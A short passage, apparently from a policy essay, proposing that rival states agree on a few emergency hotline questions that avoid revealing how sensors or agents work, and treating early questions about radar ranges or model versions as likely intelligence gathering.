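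The two sides could agree beforehand on a short list of questions that each will answer in an emergency, such as whether it fired, whether it has stopped, and whether anything else is on its way. None of the answers would reveal how a sensor or an agent works. Questions about causes can wait for the investigation. A state that keeps asking about radar ranges or model versions in the first hour is probably trying to gather intelligence rather than deal with the emergency.
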